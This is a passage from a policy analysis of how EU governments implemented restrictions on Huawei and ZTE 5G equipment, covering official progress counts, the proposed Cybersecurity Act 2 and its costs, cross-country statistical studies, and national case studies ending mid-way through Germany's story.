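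Cullen International found only ten countries, nine of them in the EU, that were restricting Huawei or ZTE equipment in practice. The count could be lower than in 2023 even if no government had lifted its restrictions, because the earlier count included confidential decisions that governments reported to the committee, while an outside firm can count only what it finds. The two surveys may also define a restriction differently. In Belgium, for example, Cullen International found no ban but did find a timetable for operators to remove high-risk equipment. The figures suggest that governments did not introduce many new public restrictions in those three years.

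In January 2026 the Commission gave a higher number, 13 member states with restrictions, in a passage that relies on the 2023 progress report. In that report, ten states had used their powers and three were still working on it. If the Commission added these together to get 13, its figure includes no progress since that report and counts the three states as if they had finished.

Political pressure had increased in the meantime. On 15 June 2023, the European Commission stated in its *Communication from the Commission* (2023) that Huawei and ZTE pose "materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers" and that the national decisions to exclude them were justified. It also applied the toolbox's criteria to its own communications systems. The toolbox had let each government decide which suppliers were high-risk, so the Commission's statement gave guidance that a hesitant government might have wanted.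 If unclear wording had been the main obstacle, more restrictions should have followed.

Cullen International found that Croatia, Denmark, Finland, France and the Netherlands explicitly let operators request state compensation if they have to remove equipment. It also found concrete timelines for removal in eight EU countries and the UK. Comparisons between countries could show whether such provisions help explain which governments acted.

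### How far to trust the figures

Both progress reports rely on governments' own answers, and the same governments had to agree on the text. Governments have a reason to describe a draft law as nearly finished, because otherwise they would have to admit that they have done nothing.

The European Court of Auditors compared the Commission's quarterly figures on 5G coverage with the situation in four countries and found problems in two. One edition listed 40 Finnish municipalities with 5G when there were 70. Nobody has published a comparable check of the answers about suppliers.

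The progress reports also give totals without naming the states, and some governments withheld details for national security reasons or because they hadn't yet made a decision. To test whether, for example, poorer states or states with more Huawei equipment were slower to act, a researcher would need other sources, which have their own gaps.

In 2023 only ten states required operators to report their plans for buying 5G equipment. The Commission thinks most national authorities probably don't know exactly which suppliers' equipment is in the networks they oversee. If the Commission is right, a ministry can accurately report that it has issued an order without being able to tell whether the network is any safer.

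This is why the debate relies so heavily on consultants' estimates. Strand Consult, a Danish firm, estimates that 41 percent of mobile subscribers in Europe have access to 5G radio networks from high-risk suppliers, and that those suppliers account for more than 40 percent of the 5G radio network in eleven member states. A more recent estimate, which the Commission also uses, puts the average share at about 32 percent, but it doesn't come from an official inventory either. The lower figure may reflect a real decline, but the two can't be compared to measure change, because 41 percent is a share of subscribers and 32 percent is a share of the market.

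Operators' purchases are also hard to attribute to the toolbox. By 2023, in at least eight member states, one or more operators had switched from a non-EU supplier of radio equipment to an EU one. But the NIS Cooperation Group noted that some had switched before their government decided on any restrictions, or in countries that still had none. These operators may have expected a ban, listened to security advice or received a better offer. In at least two states, an operator had switched from an EU supplier to a non-EU one.

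Finally, some of the 14 states with no restrictions in place or in preparation may have had no high-risk equipment in their 5G networks to restrict. The Commission treated such states as a separate category in 2026 but did not publish how many there were, so 14 may overstate the number of governments that were tolerating a serious risk.

### The turn to binding law

The European Parliament called for binding rules on technology supply chains in June 2023, the month of the second progress report. The Commission proposed them on 20 January 2026, almost six years after the toolbox. The proposal, the Cybersecurity Act 2, would replace the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act and cover "non-technical" risks, mainly that a foreign state could use its influence over a supplier to disrupt a service or plant hidden weaknesses in a product (Cullen International, *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to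 restrict high risk ICT suppliers*, 2026).

Under the proposal, the Commission could designate countries that pose cybersecurity concerns, and high-risk suppliers linked to them. Mobile operators would then have 36 months to remove a designated supplier's components from key parts of their 5G networks. Operators that break the supply chain rules could face fines of up to 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, according to *European Commission announces new cybersecurity package*, a law firm's note on Mondaq. A separate proposal, the Digital Networks Act, would make compliance a condition of an operator's general authorisation to provide services.

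This removes the step at which the toolbox most often stalled, a national government's decision to use its powers. The Commission's decision would bind operators in every member state, including those whose governments had chosen not to act. But national authorities would still supervise the operators, so an operator's chance of being caught breaking the rules would depend partly on how closely each government checks.

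The Commission based the proposal on the EU's powers over the single market, a route that the European Court of Auditors had pointed out in 2022. The Commission's main argument for a law was the toolbox's record. It said the results were uneven because nobody was obliged to follow measures against non-technical risks, and it expected further voluntary recommendations to have the same result. But the record can't show that the missing obligation was the only cause, because all 27 states were under the same voluntary framework and some still acted.

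The Commission also predicted that, without a new law, dependence on high-risk suppliers would keep growing in sectors such as telecoms. Its own 5G figures don't support this well, since it noted elsewhere that these suppliers' share of radio equipment seemed to have fallen slightly.

### Three options and their costs

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) compares three options for supply chains. Option D.1 would have continued with soft law, adding more joint risk assessments and voluntary toolboxes for products such as undersea cables and scanning equipment. Option D.2 would have made the 5G toolbox a legal duty for member states. Option D.3, which the Commission chose, creates a general framework for any critical technology, starting with telecoms.

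D.1 was by far the cheapest for governments, but it would leave 5G as it was. The Commission estimated that each new toolbox would cost €141,250 in staff time, assuming 25 experts spent a fifth of their working hours on it for six months. The staff also considered a new Commission recommendation urging states to carry out the 5G toolbox, but dropped it early because they expected it to change little.

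None of the options was a stronger voluntary framework, such as one that published each country's results or provided EU money to replace equipment. The comparison gives good reasons to doubt that continuing the existing approach would work, but it does not show that a better-designed voluntary framework would have failed too.

Under D.2 and D.3, the Commission put the cost of replacing 5G equipment at €3.4 to 4.3 billion a year for three years, or about €10 to 13 billion in all. It based this estimate on operators' 5G investment since 2019, assumed that 32 to 40 percent of the equipment came from high-risk suppliers, and allowed for normal yearly replacement. Each subscriber would pay roughly €6.50 to €8.30 a year during the phase-out if operators passed on the whole cost, which the Commission thought unlikely.

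The estimate is rough because its market shares come from consultants and the press, and its investment figures come from the Commission's 5G Observatory. The auditors had found errors in the Observatory's coverage data. The average also doesn't show how much the cost would vary between operators. An operator that never bought from Huawei or ZTE would pay nothing, while one that built most of its network with their equipment could face a very large bill. The Commission expected no extra cost in states that already restrict all the key parts of the network.

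The benefits are harder to value. The Commission estimated that other suppliers would gain up to €2 billion a year in sales. That helps European manufacturers, but most of the money would otherwise have gone to their Chinese competitors, so it doesn't reduce what operators pay. The main benefit is a lower risk of spying and disruption, but Commission staff lacked the data to quantify how much each option would reduce that risk. The claim that the benefits will largely offset the costs in the long term is therefore a judgement.

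The European Parliament's research service accepted that the EU's cybersecurity rules needed reform but criticised parts of the Commission's impact assessment. Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps* reports that the service found no separate section on whether the measures were proportionate. The Commission had also left out the standard grid that shows why the EU should act instead of the member states, despite the proposal's political importance. Both omissions matter for 5G because governments regard supplier bans as a question of national security.

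The research service also found that some options were partly cumulative and so not real alternatives. This applies to D.2 and D.3, since D.3 includes D.2's 5G measures and adds to them. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal quality board, first gave the draft a negative opinion, then a positive one with reservations.

### What governments did when the rules became binding

In May 2026, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE asked for a narrower law in *Fixing certification supply chains and critical entities*. It wanted restrictions only where existing EU rules can't deal with a clearly identified risk, clear criteria and timelines, and a meaningful role for member states in deciding which suppliers are high-risk.

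In October the chief executives of 17 European telecoms operators issued a joint statement against the removal rules. They warned that replacing equipment could use up the funds needed for 5G and 6G and disrupt services, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026). The Chinese state owns the newspaper and has an interest in publicising such objections, but one would expect the firms that would have to pay to oppose the rules.

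China objected as well, at a World Trade Organization meeting in June, according to *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026) in Global Times, another state-run outlet. China asked the EU to delete or substantially amend the rules on countries of concern and high-risk suppliers, arguing that they discriminate against particular countries and violate trade law.

The member states then tried to soften the text. In September, governments proposed replacing the fixed 36-month deadline with one that would depend on the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*, which cites Reuters. They had also dropped the power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks, according to reports in late November. Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan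 to designate countries such as China*, notes that the rule could have applied to any country outside the EU, although observers generally thought it was aimed at China.

The governments have not dropped all restrictions. Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers could still face limits in critical infrastructure, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). Parliament must also agree to the final text, so the designation of countries could return in some form.

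These changes suggest that governments held back under the toolbox for reasons beyond any fear of being the only one to offend China. An EU-wide designation would have greatly reduced that risk, because the Commission would have named the country and all 27 states would have acted together, yet the hesitant governments dropped it. They may have feared that China would retaliate against European exports even after a joint decision, and they may also have wanted to keep control over a question of national security.

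The request for flexible deadlines suggests that governments are concerned about cost. They asked for more time where networks would be difficult to convert or alternatives are scarce, which is where a phase-out is most expensive. A lack of legal powers can't explain the request, since nearly all of these governments already have those powers. A staff shortage can't easily explain it either, because a fixed deadline is simpler to administer than one that varies with the network.

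This evidence is limited because the member states negotiate as a group and the reports don't show which governments asked for which changes. Some that wanted more time may already have restricted Huawei and been protecting transition periods in their own laws. Governments reportedly asked to change the pace of removal, and a state that accepts a binding duty with a longer timetable has still conceded more than it did under the toolbox.

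It is too early to say whether the threat of regulation increased uptake. Cullen International carried out its survey only two months after the Commission's proposal, so the results mostly reflect earlier government decisions. The proposal could even slow national action for a while, because a government that expects the EU to restrict a supplier can avoid a dispute with its own operators by waiting and letting the Commission take the blame.

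## Cross-country statistics: what predicted governments' stance on Huawei

The official progress reports give totals without naming countries, so they can't show what the governments that restricted Huawei had in common. Political scientists have tried to find out by comparing many countries. *The US Way or Huawei?* (Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen, 2023), the most detailed attempt, scored the stance of 70 governments and compared the scores with each country's size, trade and military ties to the United States. Military dependence on the US was the best predictor. However, the scores measure something looser than uptake of the 5G toolbox, and the published results contain several errors.

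### The American campaign against Huawei

In 2012, before 5G existed, the intelligence committee of the House of Representatives called Huawei a threat to national security and advised private American firms not to do business with it. In May 2019 President Trump signed an order that effectively shut Huawei out of American 5G networks, and US officials urged other governments to exclude it too. According to Friis and Lysne in *Huawei, 5G and Security* (2021), the officials argued that depending on a Chinese supplier was itself a security risk, regardless of how well the equipment worked.

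The campaign combined threats with offers. According to *Who's Afraid of Huawei?* (Taylor, 2019), the US threatened to limit trade and intelligence sharing with close allies that used Huawei in their 5G networks. In August 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the Clean Network, a programme for countries and phone companies that excluded untrusted suppliers. By late 2020 the US government listed 53 "clean" countries and territories and 180 phone companies, according to its website ShareAmerica (2020).

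PISM's *The Clean Network Initiative as an Element of the U.S.-China Competition* reports that the US House of Representatives also discussed a bill to help pay for 5G networks in a group of central and eastern European states. The US offered to help Ecuador pay off its debt to China, and Ecuador's major operator later chose Nokia. A Balkan specialist told DW that American officials approached each state in the region separately, "promising some deals, economic and political".

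In the decision rule set out earlier, a threat to withhold intelligence raises the penalty *s*, and an offer of money raises the outside reward *m*. Both should make a government that depends on the US more likely to restrict Huawei.

### How the study scored 70 governments

Christie and colleagues studied the top third of the world's economies by GDP, excluding the US and China. They searched Google News for each country's name with "Huawei" and "5G", mostly for the year up to 15 October 2021, and usually relied on three or four articles per country. They gave each government a score from 1 to 4.

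| Score | Meaning | States | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full use of Huawei without apparent restrictions | 18 | Hungary, Russia, Switzerland |
| 2 | Open approach: the government leaves the choice to operators, or the country already uses Huawei in trials | 23 | Austria, Brazil, South Korea |
| 3 | Substantial legal barriers, a 5G security agreement with the US, or major operators that chose other suppliers | 23 | Germany, Greece, Norway |
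| 4 | Full ban | 6 | Australia, Japan, Poland, Romania, Sweden, UK |

Christie and colleagues tested three explanations from international relations. The first is that states respond to how threatening they find China, although the theory doesn't predict whether a threatened state will resist China or accommodate it. The predictors were GDP, military spending and distance from Beijing. The second is that the US acts as a patron, whose clients follow its wishes in return for protection. Its predictors were an alliance or partnership with the US, the number of US troops in the country, and the share of its imported weapons that came from the US. The third, which goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman, is that a state avoids offending the countries it trades with. Its predictors were the shares of each country's imports, exports and total trade that involved China or the US.

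The scores are ranks, so a 4 isn't twice as restrictive as a 2. The researchers therefore used ordered logit, a method for ranked outcomes. It assumes that each government has some underlying degree of resistance to Huawei, which nobody can observe directly, and that "cut points" divide this scale into the four scores. For each cut point *m*, the standard form of the model is

**ln [P(score above m) / P(score of m or below)] = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … − τₘ**

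The X terms are the country's characteristics, the β terms are their estimated weights, and τₘ is the position of the cut point. The estimated weight for a US alliance was 1.048, and e raised to that power is about 2.9. An ally's odds of scoring above 1 were therefore about 2.9 times those of a similar non-ally. Because the weights are the same at every cut point, the same ratio applies to the odds of scoring above 2 and above 3.

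With only 70 countries, a single model can't hold a dozen predictors, so the researchers fitted one model for each explanation.

### Security ties, economic size and trade

The results are clearest for security ties. The table shows the predicted chance of each of the two extreme scores when one characteristic changes and the others stay at their averages.

| Country | Full use of Huawei | Full ban |
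|---|---|---|
| No US alliance | 40.7% | 2.1% |
| US ally | 20.4% | 6.0% |
| Fewest US troops | 44.4% | 2.2% |
| Most US troops | 5.1% | 25.3% |
| No weapons from the US | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| Highest share of weapons from the US | 7.5% | 18.1% |

These differences are large, but the troop and weapons figures compare the most extreme cases in the data. In a more ordinary comparison, a country hosting ten times as many US troops as another has roughly double the odds of a higher score. Even a country with the most US troops had only about a one in four chance of imposing a full ban. The result for alliances is less certain, because its 95 percent confidence interval runs from slightly lower odds to about nine times higher.

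Larger economies were also more restrictive. A country with twice another's GDP had about 40 percent higher odds of a higher score. Countries with larger military budgets also scored higher, while distance from Beijing made no clear difference. Christie and colleagues suggest that powerful states can better withstand Chinese retaliation. But larger economies also tend to have better-staffed telecoms regulators and attract more equipment suppliers, so the capacity explanation would predict the same result.

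Of the six trade measures, only the share of a country's imports that came from China had a statistically significant association with its stance on Huawei. Countries with a larger share were more accepting of the company. Christie and colleagues conclude that trade with China might matter a little and that trade with the US does not.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak, so whether trade dependence predicted governments' stance remains an open question. The trade model covers only 52 countries and has six predictors, although the researchers had said they would use no more than four or five. Total trade is the sum of imports and exports, so the model can't easily separate the effects of these overlapping predictors and may miss a real one. The estimate for imports also isn't small, since an import share ten percentage points higher cuts the estimated odds of a higher score by more than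 half.

Some of the apparent effect of US troops may be an effect of economic size. Several countries that host many US troops, such as Japan, Germany and the UK, have very large economies, and no published model includes both troops and GDP. None of the models includes how much Huawei equipment was already installed, so the study can't test whether the cost of replacing it deterred governments from restricting Huawei.

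### Errors in the published results

The paper describes a four-score outcome, which should have three cut points, but the regression table lists five, which implies six categories. Christie and colleagues did run a six-category version as a check, splitting each of the two middle scores in half.

The log-likelihood confirms that the table reports the six-category version. It measures how well a model's probabilities fit the actual scores, and values closer to zero are better. A model with no predictors, which gives every country the same chance of each of the four scores, has a log-likelihood of about −90.4. The table gives −106.7 for the model with GDP and military spending. Adding predictors can't make the fit worse, so that model must have used an outcome with more than four categories. The researchers say the six-category results were slightly more significant, so the table probably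 makes the findings look a little stronger than they were in the main analysis.

The predicted percentages seem to come from the four-category version, as they should. With the table's cut points, a country with a 5.1 percent chance of full use would have about a 33 percent chance of a full ban, rather than the 25.3 percent given in the text.

Two other numbers are inconsistent. The text gives a z-score of 2.95 for US troops, but dividing the coefficient by its standard error (0.283 / 0.107) gives about 2.6. Both values are significant at the 1 percent level, so this discrepancy is minor. The one for imports from China is more serious. A coefficient of −0.082 with a standard error of 0.012 gives a z-score of −6.8, which would make it by far the strongest result in the study, but the table marks it as significant at 5 percent and the text at 10 percent. The standard error is probably a misprint,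 but if it is right, the conclusion that trade matters little is wrong.

### What the scores measured

A government could score 3 in several ways, which correspond to different levels of uptake. Denmark scored 3 for a new law, and Finland for one that officials might use against Huawei. Portugal and Norway had no official restrictions, but their main operators had chosen other suppliers. The Czech Republic, Slovakia and Bulgaria had signed 5G security agreements with the US.

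Counting those agreements makes the argument partly circular. The study tests whether countries that depend on the US follow its wishes on Huawei, but a country could score highly by signing a document with the US about Huawei's market. Some association between dependence and the score is therefore built into the data.

Bulgaria's score rests entirely on one such document, the US State Department's *United States - Republic of Bulgaria Joint Declaration on 5G Security* (2020), in which the two governments declare a desire to strengthen their cooperation on 5G. Bulgaria endorsed 5G security in that declaration, but adoption did not follow. According to Cullen International, Bulgaria and Greece still had no national framework for high-risk suppliers in March 2026. Greece had scored 3 because its largest operator chose Ericsson and the government was considering a ban.

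Poland is the most serious case, because it is one of only six countries with a score of 4. Christie and colleagues based that score on a 2019 agreement with the US and on later security criteria for operators. They described the Czech and Slovak agreements in almost the same words, as "effectively shutting Huawei out", but gave those countries a 3. Cullen International's *Update on 5G security measures across Europe* (2024) found explicit bans in only four EU states (Estonia, Germany, Romania and Sweden). Gontarek's *Ustawa o KSC podpisana* (2026) reports that Poland's president signed the country's new cybersecurity law only in February 2026 and also referred it to the Constitutional Tribunal. The law took effect on 3 April, according to Kościelska's *NIS2 uderza w łańcuch dostaw* (2026).

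The scores also suggest much more action against Huawei than the official counts do. Of the 20 EU states in the sample, 17 scored 3 or 4 in October 2021. Nearly three years later, *Eleven EU countries took 5G security measures to ban Huawei, ZTE* (Kroet, 2024) reported, citing a Commission spokesperson, that 11 of the 27 members had used their legal powers. So the study is better evidence about which governments publicly sided with the United States than about which ones implemented the toolbox.

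### Public opinion in 11 countries

Governments might also have been responding to their voters. Rühlig and Turcsányi (2023), in *Evaluating Public Support for Chinese Vendors in Europe's 5G Infrastructure*, tested this with a September and October 2020 online survey of 1,500 people in each of ten EU countries and the UK. On average, 31.8 percent approved of cooperating with China on 5G, compared with 41.8 percent for the US and 66.3 percent for other EU countries. The survey took place late in Trump's first term, and Rühlig and Turcsányi think support for working with the US had risen by 2023.

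The table sets these answers beside the Chinese share of radio equipment that Rühlig and Turcsányi report and the scores from Christie and colleagues.

| Country | Approve of 5G cooperation with China | Chinese share of radio equipment | Score in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 19.4% | None in 5G | 4 |
| Czech Republic | 20.6% | None in 5G | 3 |
| UK | 20.8% | Above 40% | 4 |
| France | 24.9% | Low | 3 |
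| Germany | 30.8% | 59% | 3 |
| Slovakia | 31.8% | None in 5G | 3 |
| Poland | 32.1% | 38% | 4 |
| Hungary | 36.5% | High | 1 |
| Italy | 36.6% | Above 50% | 3 |
| Latvia | 44.8% | None in 5G | Not in the sample |
| Spain | 51.2% | Below 40% | 3 |

Public opinion poorly predicted how much Chinese equipment a country's networks contained. Latvians were among the most open to Chinese suppliers, yet Latvia had no Chinese equipment in its 5G radio network. Germans were about as sceptical as Slovaks, but Chinese firms supplied 59 percent of Germany's 5G radio equipment and none of Slovakia's. Rühlig and Turcsányi conclude that public opinion did not drive the differences between governments.

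The 2021 scores do little better. Among countries with a score of 3, the Chinese share of 5G radio equipment ranged from zero to 59 percent, and two of the three countries with a full ban still had around 40 percent. Timing partly explains the UK's share, because the government gave operators until the end of 2027 to remove Huawei's equipment, but Poland had no such order.

In the same survey, distrust of China and dislike of its foreign policy were the best predictors of opposition to Chinese suppliers in every country. Economic concerns came next, and views on technology and cybersecurity came last. This ranking should be read with some caution, because someone with a generally bad opinion of China will probably answer questions about trust, foreign policy and Huawei negatively, so the answers may all reflect one underlying attitude.

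### Later studies and the EU on its own

*Technology War Frontier* (Li, 2024), a later master's thesis at the University of Chicago, covers more countries but adds little independent evidence. Li sorted 185 countries by whether they restricted Chinese 5G equipment. Countries that received more American weapons were more likely to restrict it, and those that received more Chinese weapons were less likely to. However, Li counted joining the Clean Network as a restriction, which creates the same circularity as before.

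Li also found that countries with more trade with China were more likely to restrict Huawei, the opposite of what Christie and colleagues found for imports. But Li's trade figures are estimates from a formula based mainly on GDP and distance. A large economy gets a high figure regardless of how much it buys from China, so the result may again reflect economic size.

No peer-reviewed study seems to have run a similar test on EU members alone. The closest substitute is *Is there a correlation between European nations' level of Chinese telecom equipment* (2025) by Strand Consult, a persistent critic of Huawei. The consultancy judged that ten of the 27 members had fully implemented the toolbox, seven had implemented a significant part, six a limited part, and four (Austria, Bulgaria, Cyprus and Hungary) none of it.

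Strand Consult says that countries with more Chinese equipment lag behind in implementing the toolbox. Chinese firms supplied 67 percent of 5G infrastructure in Austria, 65 percent in Bulgaria and 62 percent in Hungary, but none in Denmark, which had finished implementing it. These figures fit the explanation that a large installed base makes governments reluctant to act, but restrictions also reduce the Chinese share, so the same figures would appear even if the installed base had no influence on governments.

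The share of Chinese equipment before the toolbox is more informative, and Belgium and Romania don't fit the cost explanation well. According to European Business Review's *Seventeen EU countries not ready to cut China 5G dependence* (2025), that share fell from 100 percent in late 2019 to 41 percent in late 2024 in Belgium, and from 61 to 44 percent in Romania. Strand Consult puts both countries in its top group. A large installed base evidently didn't stop every government from acting, though two countries are too few to show how much it mattered on average.

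Worldwide, larger economies were more restrictive, but the pattern seems to be different inside the EU. Strand Consult finds slower progress in the EU's larger economies, with Germany, France and Italy all in the "limited" group. The worldwide pattern may mostly reflect differences between Europe and poorer regions, in which case it does little to explain why one EU member acted and another didn't.

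The same list provides a rough test of whether security ties mattered. Of the 23 EU members that belong to NATO, 16 are in the top two groups, compared with one (Malta) of the four that don't. This fits the patron explanation, but if NATO membership made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in eight. The groupings are also Strand Consult's own judgements. Strand Consult lists Greece as having significant implementation, although Cullen International found no framework there a year later.

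### What so few countries cannot show

The association between US troops and restrictions could arise without any American pressure. A government that fears an attack by a hostile neighbour may invite US troops and avoid Chinese equipment for the same reason. Allies also share intelligence, and American evidence may have persuaded them of the risk. Either explanation would produce much the same statistics as a fear of losing American protection.

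Data from a single date can't separate these possibilities, because they don't show what changed first. Positions were also changing quickly, including those of two NATO members, Canada and Turkey. Canada banned Huawei in May 2022, which would raise its score from 3 to 4. Two months earlier, the Turkish operator Türk Telekom had signed a 5G agreement with Huawei, which Christie and colleagues think arguably lowers Turkey's score from 2 to 1.

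The 70 countries' decisions were also not independent. The EU members in the sample had all agreed to the same toolbox, and governments watch what their neighbours decide. When countries copy one another, the true uncertainty is larger than the published figures, which are calculated as if each country were a separate case. The results for full bans are especially fragile because they rest on six countries, or five without Poland.

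Individual allies often did not fit the pattern. *Decoupling from China* (Lee, Han and Zhu, 2022) compares Australia, Japan and South Korea, three close allies that the US expected to support it against Huawei. Australia and Japan scored 4. South Korea, which hosts one of the largest American forces abroad, scored 2 because its government said it would not interfere in companies' decisions. Kuwait and Qatar also have large US bases, and both scored 1.

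## Comparative case studies: how governments reached different 5G decisions

Christie and colleagues found that governments with close security ties to the United States were more likely to restrict Huawei. Japan and Germany are US allies with large American bases, yet Japan shut Huawei out of its 5G networks in December 2018, while Germany was still debating what to do about its antennas in November 2026. Case studies of such decisions suggest that timing mattered a great deal, because operators kept buying equipment while governments argued.

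### Who made the decision in four countries

Calcara (2023), in *From Quiet to Noisy Politics*, argues that the political system determined whether governments or phone companies controlled the decision once Huawei had become a public controversy. A strong executive can act quickly and will centralise the decision. A coalition government, whose parties may disagree about China, will leave it to the companies to avoid a crisis. Political scientists usually expect the government to take over in public controversies, because companies have most influence over technical questions that few voters notice. Calcara also expects governments with close ties to industry to work through informal contacts, and the others to rely on formal rules and contracts. He chose one country for each combination of political system and industry ties.

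| | Strong executive | Coalition government |
|---|---|---|
| Close informal ties to industry | France | Italy |
| Formal, arm's-length relations | UK | Netherlands |

In France, all four main operators had partnered with Huawei, and the government first hoped they would drop the company voluntarily. Orange, in which the state held a 23 percent stake, did so for its French 5G network in December 2018, but the other three kept working with Huawei. The government then tried, in February 2019, to add restrictions to an unrelated business bill. The Senate rejected them, but parliament passed a separate law that summer. It lets the prime minister refuse to authorise 5G equipment that seriously threatens national security. The law names no supplier, but Calcara says it is phasing Huawei out by 2028. Operators complained that nobody had consulted them, and Bouygues and SFR demanded compensation.

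Italy's coalition parties disagreed openly about Huawei. In March 2019 the country joined China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, and its industry minister later said that Huawei offered "the best solutions at the best prices". Parliament's intelligence committee recommended a ban. The government issued general cybersecurity rules that didn't mention Huawei, which left the choice of supplier to operators. It also extended its power to veto sensitive business deals to cover 5G. Mario Draghi's government, which took office in February 2021 with broad support, used that veto more often and repeatedly blocked deals between Huawei and the operator Fastweb.

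The Dutch justice minister wanted a tougher line on Huawei than the economics minister did. In 2019 the government set up a task force that included the three largest operators, and it essentially left the decision on Huawei to them. One operator, KPN, had already excluded Huawei from the core of its 5G network but chosen it for antennas. The Dutch intelligence service had warned against buying from countries with offensive cyber programmes, and in October 2019 the opposition proposed a ban, which the coalition voted down. KPN and the government stayed in daily contact, although Calcara had expected them to deal with each other through formal contracts.

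Calcara explains how governments decided, and says he isn't trying to predict what they decided. But he notes in his conclusion that commercial interests generally prevailed where coalitions left the choice to industry, and security concerns where the executive took control.

With one country per combination, any other difference between the four could explain the results. France began by leaving the matter to industry, and Italy ended with a more interventionist government, so both changed approach without changing their constitutions. Calcara had said he would reject his hypothesis for Italy if the executive centralised the decision, and Draghi's vetoes come close to that. He reads the vetoes as further support because Draghi had a large majority. But in that case, a government's unity at the time may matter more than the type of political system. The link to outcomes is also uncertain,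 since Strand Consult later put France and Italy in the same group, with limited implementation of the toolbox.

### Restricting Huawei without an open decision

Krolikowski and Hall (2023), in *Non-decision decisions in the Huawei 5G dilemma*, compare Japan, the UK and Germany. They argue that all three made it harder for operators to use Huawei while avoiding an open choice between the US and China. They call this a "non-decision decision", meaning a decision that a government leaves unstated, denies having made, or divides into small steps.

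On 10 December 2018, Japan's government announced that it would consider security risks as well as price when buying its own equipment. Within days the major carriers said they would not use Huawei in their 5G networks, although nobody had publicly asked them to. On 14 December the communications ministry told companies applying for 5G frequencies to pay attention to the government's purchasing policy. Japan allocates frequencies directly, so carriers had a strong reason to follow that policy. Almost a year later, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe still insisted that it targeted no particular company or country. Only one of the carriers, Softbank, had Huawei equipment in its 4G base stations, so the others had little to replace.

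Such ambiguity helps a government that expects one power or the other to punish a clear decision. Japan could deny having banned anyone, so China had no announcement to retaliate against. The UK blamed an American rule change for its ban. Germany tightened its rules gradually, and each step was less likely to provoke a response than a ban. Australia, by contrast, banned Huawei openly, and China denounced the decision and reduced imports of Australian goods.

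The comparison doesn't prove that ambiguity prevented retaliation. Krolikowski and Hall say they chose the three countries to develop their concept, not to isolate causes. Japan was the only one of the three that avoided major Chinese pressure, but Huawei also had a smaller presence there than in Britain or Germany. The concept is also so broad that it covers Britain, where the government publicly named Huawei, set a removal date and passed a law, and avoided only responsibility for the choice.

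Ambiguity has drawbacks too. Operators in Germany and the UK complained that it kept them from planning their networks. It also makes adoption harder to measure, because a count of formal bans would miss Japan, where carriers complied without one.

### The UK's reversal and its security law

BT had installed Huawei equipment across its network by 2007, after a minimal government review. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in the UK where its own staff examined the equipment for security problems. From 2014, a board chaired by the head of the national cybersecurity agency reviewed the centre's work every year. In 2018 the board reported shortcomings in Huawei's engineering and said it could offer "only limited assurance" that Britain was managing the risks.

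Ministers still preferred a partial restriction. In January 2020 Boris Johnson's government decided to keep Huawei out of the network core and limit high-risk suppliers to 35 percent of the rest, and operators indicated they would comply. Then 38 of Johnson's MPs backed an amendment to exclude Huawei entirely by 2023. They lost the vote, but by May about 50 MPs supported the rebels, enough to defeat the government. Some cared mainly about relations with the US, and others about Hong Kong, human rights or China's handling of the pandemic.

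The US then restricted Huawei's access to American chip technology. In July 2020 the British cybersecurity agency concluded that this made Huawei's products less secure and harder to check, and the government announced a full ban, with Huawei equipment to be removed from 5G networks by 2027. The technical reason was probably genuine, but it wasn't the only one. According to leaked minutes of a 2020 meeting with a Huawei lobbyist, Johnson's chief of staff said "We are caught" and cited concerns in Washington and Parliament.

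The ban on new installations began in September 2021, according to Calcara. The Telecommunications (Security) Act, which gave the full ban its legal basis, became law that November. By then, operators had been planning for about 16 months around a ban that Parliament had not yet enacted. This is fairly good evidence that an expected law can influence companies. However, the threat was unusually credible, because the government had promised legislation and many MPs wanted it to go further.

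The British case fits Calcara's theory in one respect, because the government overruled the operators. But the executive had wanted to keep Huawei in part of the network, and MPs forced it to change course.

### Germany from 2018 to 2026

Germany had more Chinese equipment to replace than most countries. Krolikowski and Hall cite Strand Consult's figures, according to which Chinese vendors supplied 65 percent of Deutsche Telekom's 4G equipment, 55 percent of Vodafone's and 50 percent of Telefónica's. In leaked documents from June 2020, Deutsche Telekom staff called a ban "Armageddon" and estimated that replacing the company's Huawei equipment would take five years and cost €3 billion. The head of Vodafone Germany warned that a ban could delay 5G by up to five years. These firms would have to pay for the replacement, so they had an incentive to make a ban look as bad as possible. Rühlig (2025),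 in *The “Huawei Saga” in Europe revisited*, points out that Deutsche Telekom's American subsidiary built its 5G network without any Huawei equipment.

The German government also feared retaliation. In December 2019 the Chinese ambassador warned that excluding Huawei would have "consequences". China bought only 6 to 8 percent of German exports in the years around the warning, but carmakers depended on it far more. Audi and Mercedes were selling about one in three of their cars there, so the threat was serious for a politically powerful industry.

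The German ministries disagreed for years. In October 2018 the government said that it had no legal basis for excluding a supplier and didn't plan to create one. Chancellor Angela Merkel and the federal cybersecurity agency wanted to keep Huawei in the market, and the agency's head argued that the agency could control the risk. The foreign ministry and the intelligence services were sceptical. Most parties were divided internally, and only the Greens consistently called for decisive restrictions.

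In April 2021 Germany's parliament passed a new IT security law that let officials judge suppliers on political grounds as well as technical ones. Merkel had tried to keep the political test out, but members of her own party overruled her. Under the law, the interior, foreign and economics ministries and the Chancellery could each block a ban on Huawei. Germany had adopted the main legal power in the toolbox, but for the next three years it didn't exclude Huawei.

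By 2023 the interior ministry wanted to act. In March it asked operators for a list of their Huawei components, and in September an internal paper described an "urgent need for action". The interior, economics and foreign ministries wanted operators to replace Chinese equipment at least in sensitive places such as Berlin and areas near NATO sites. The transport ministry repeated the operators' warnings about cost and coverage. The Chancellery, by then under Olaf Scholz, sided with the transport ministry, mainly because it feared that operators would sue for compensation, a fear the justice ministry did not share.

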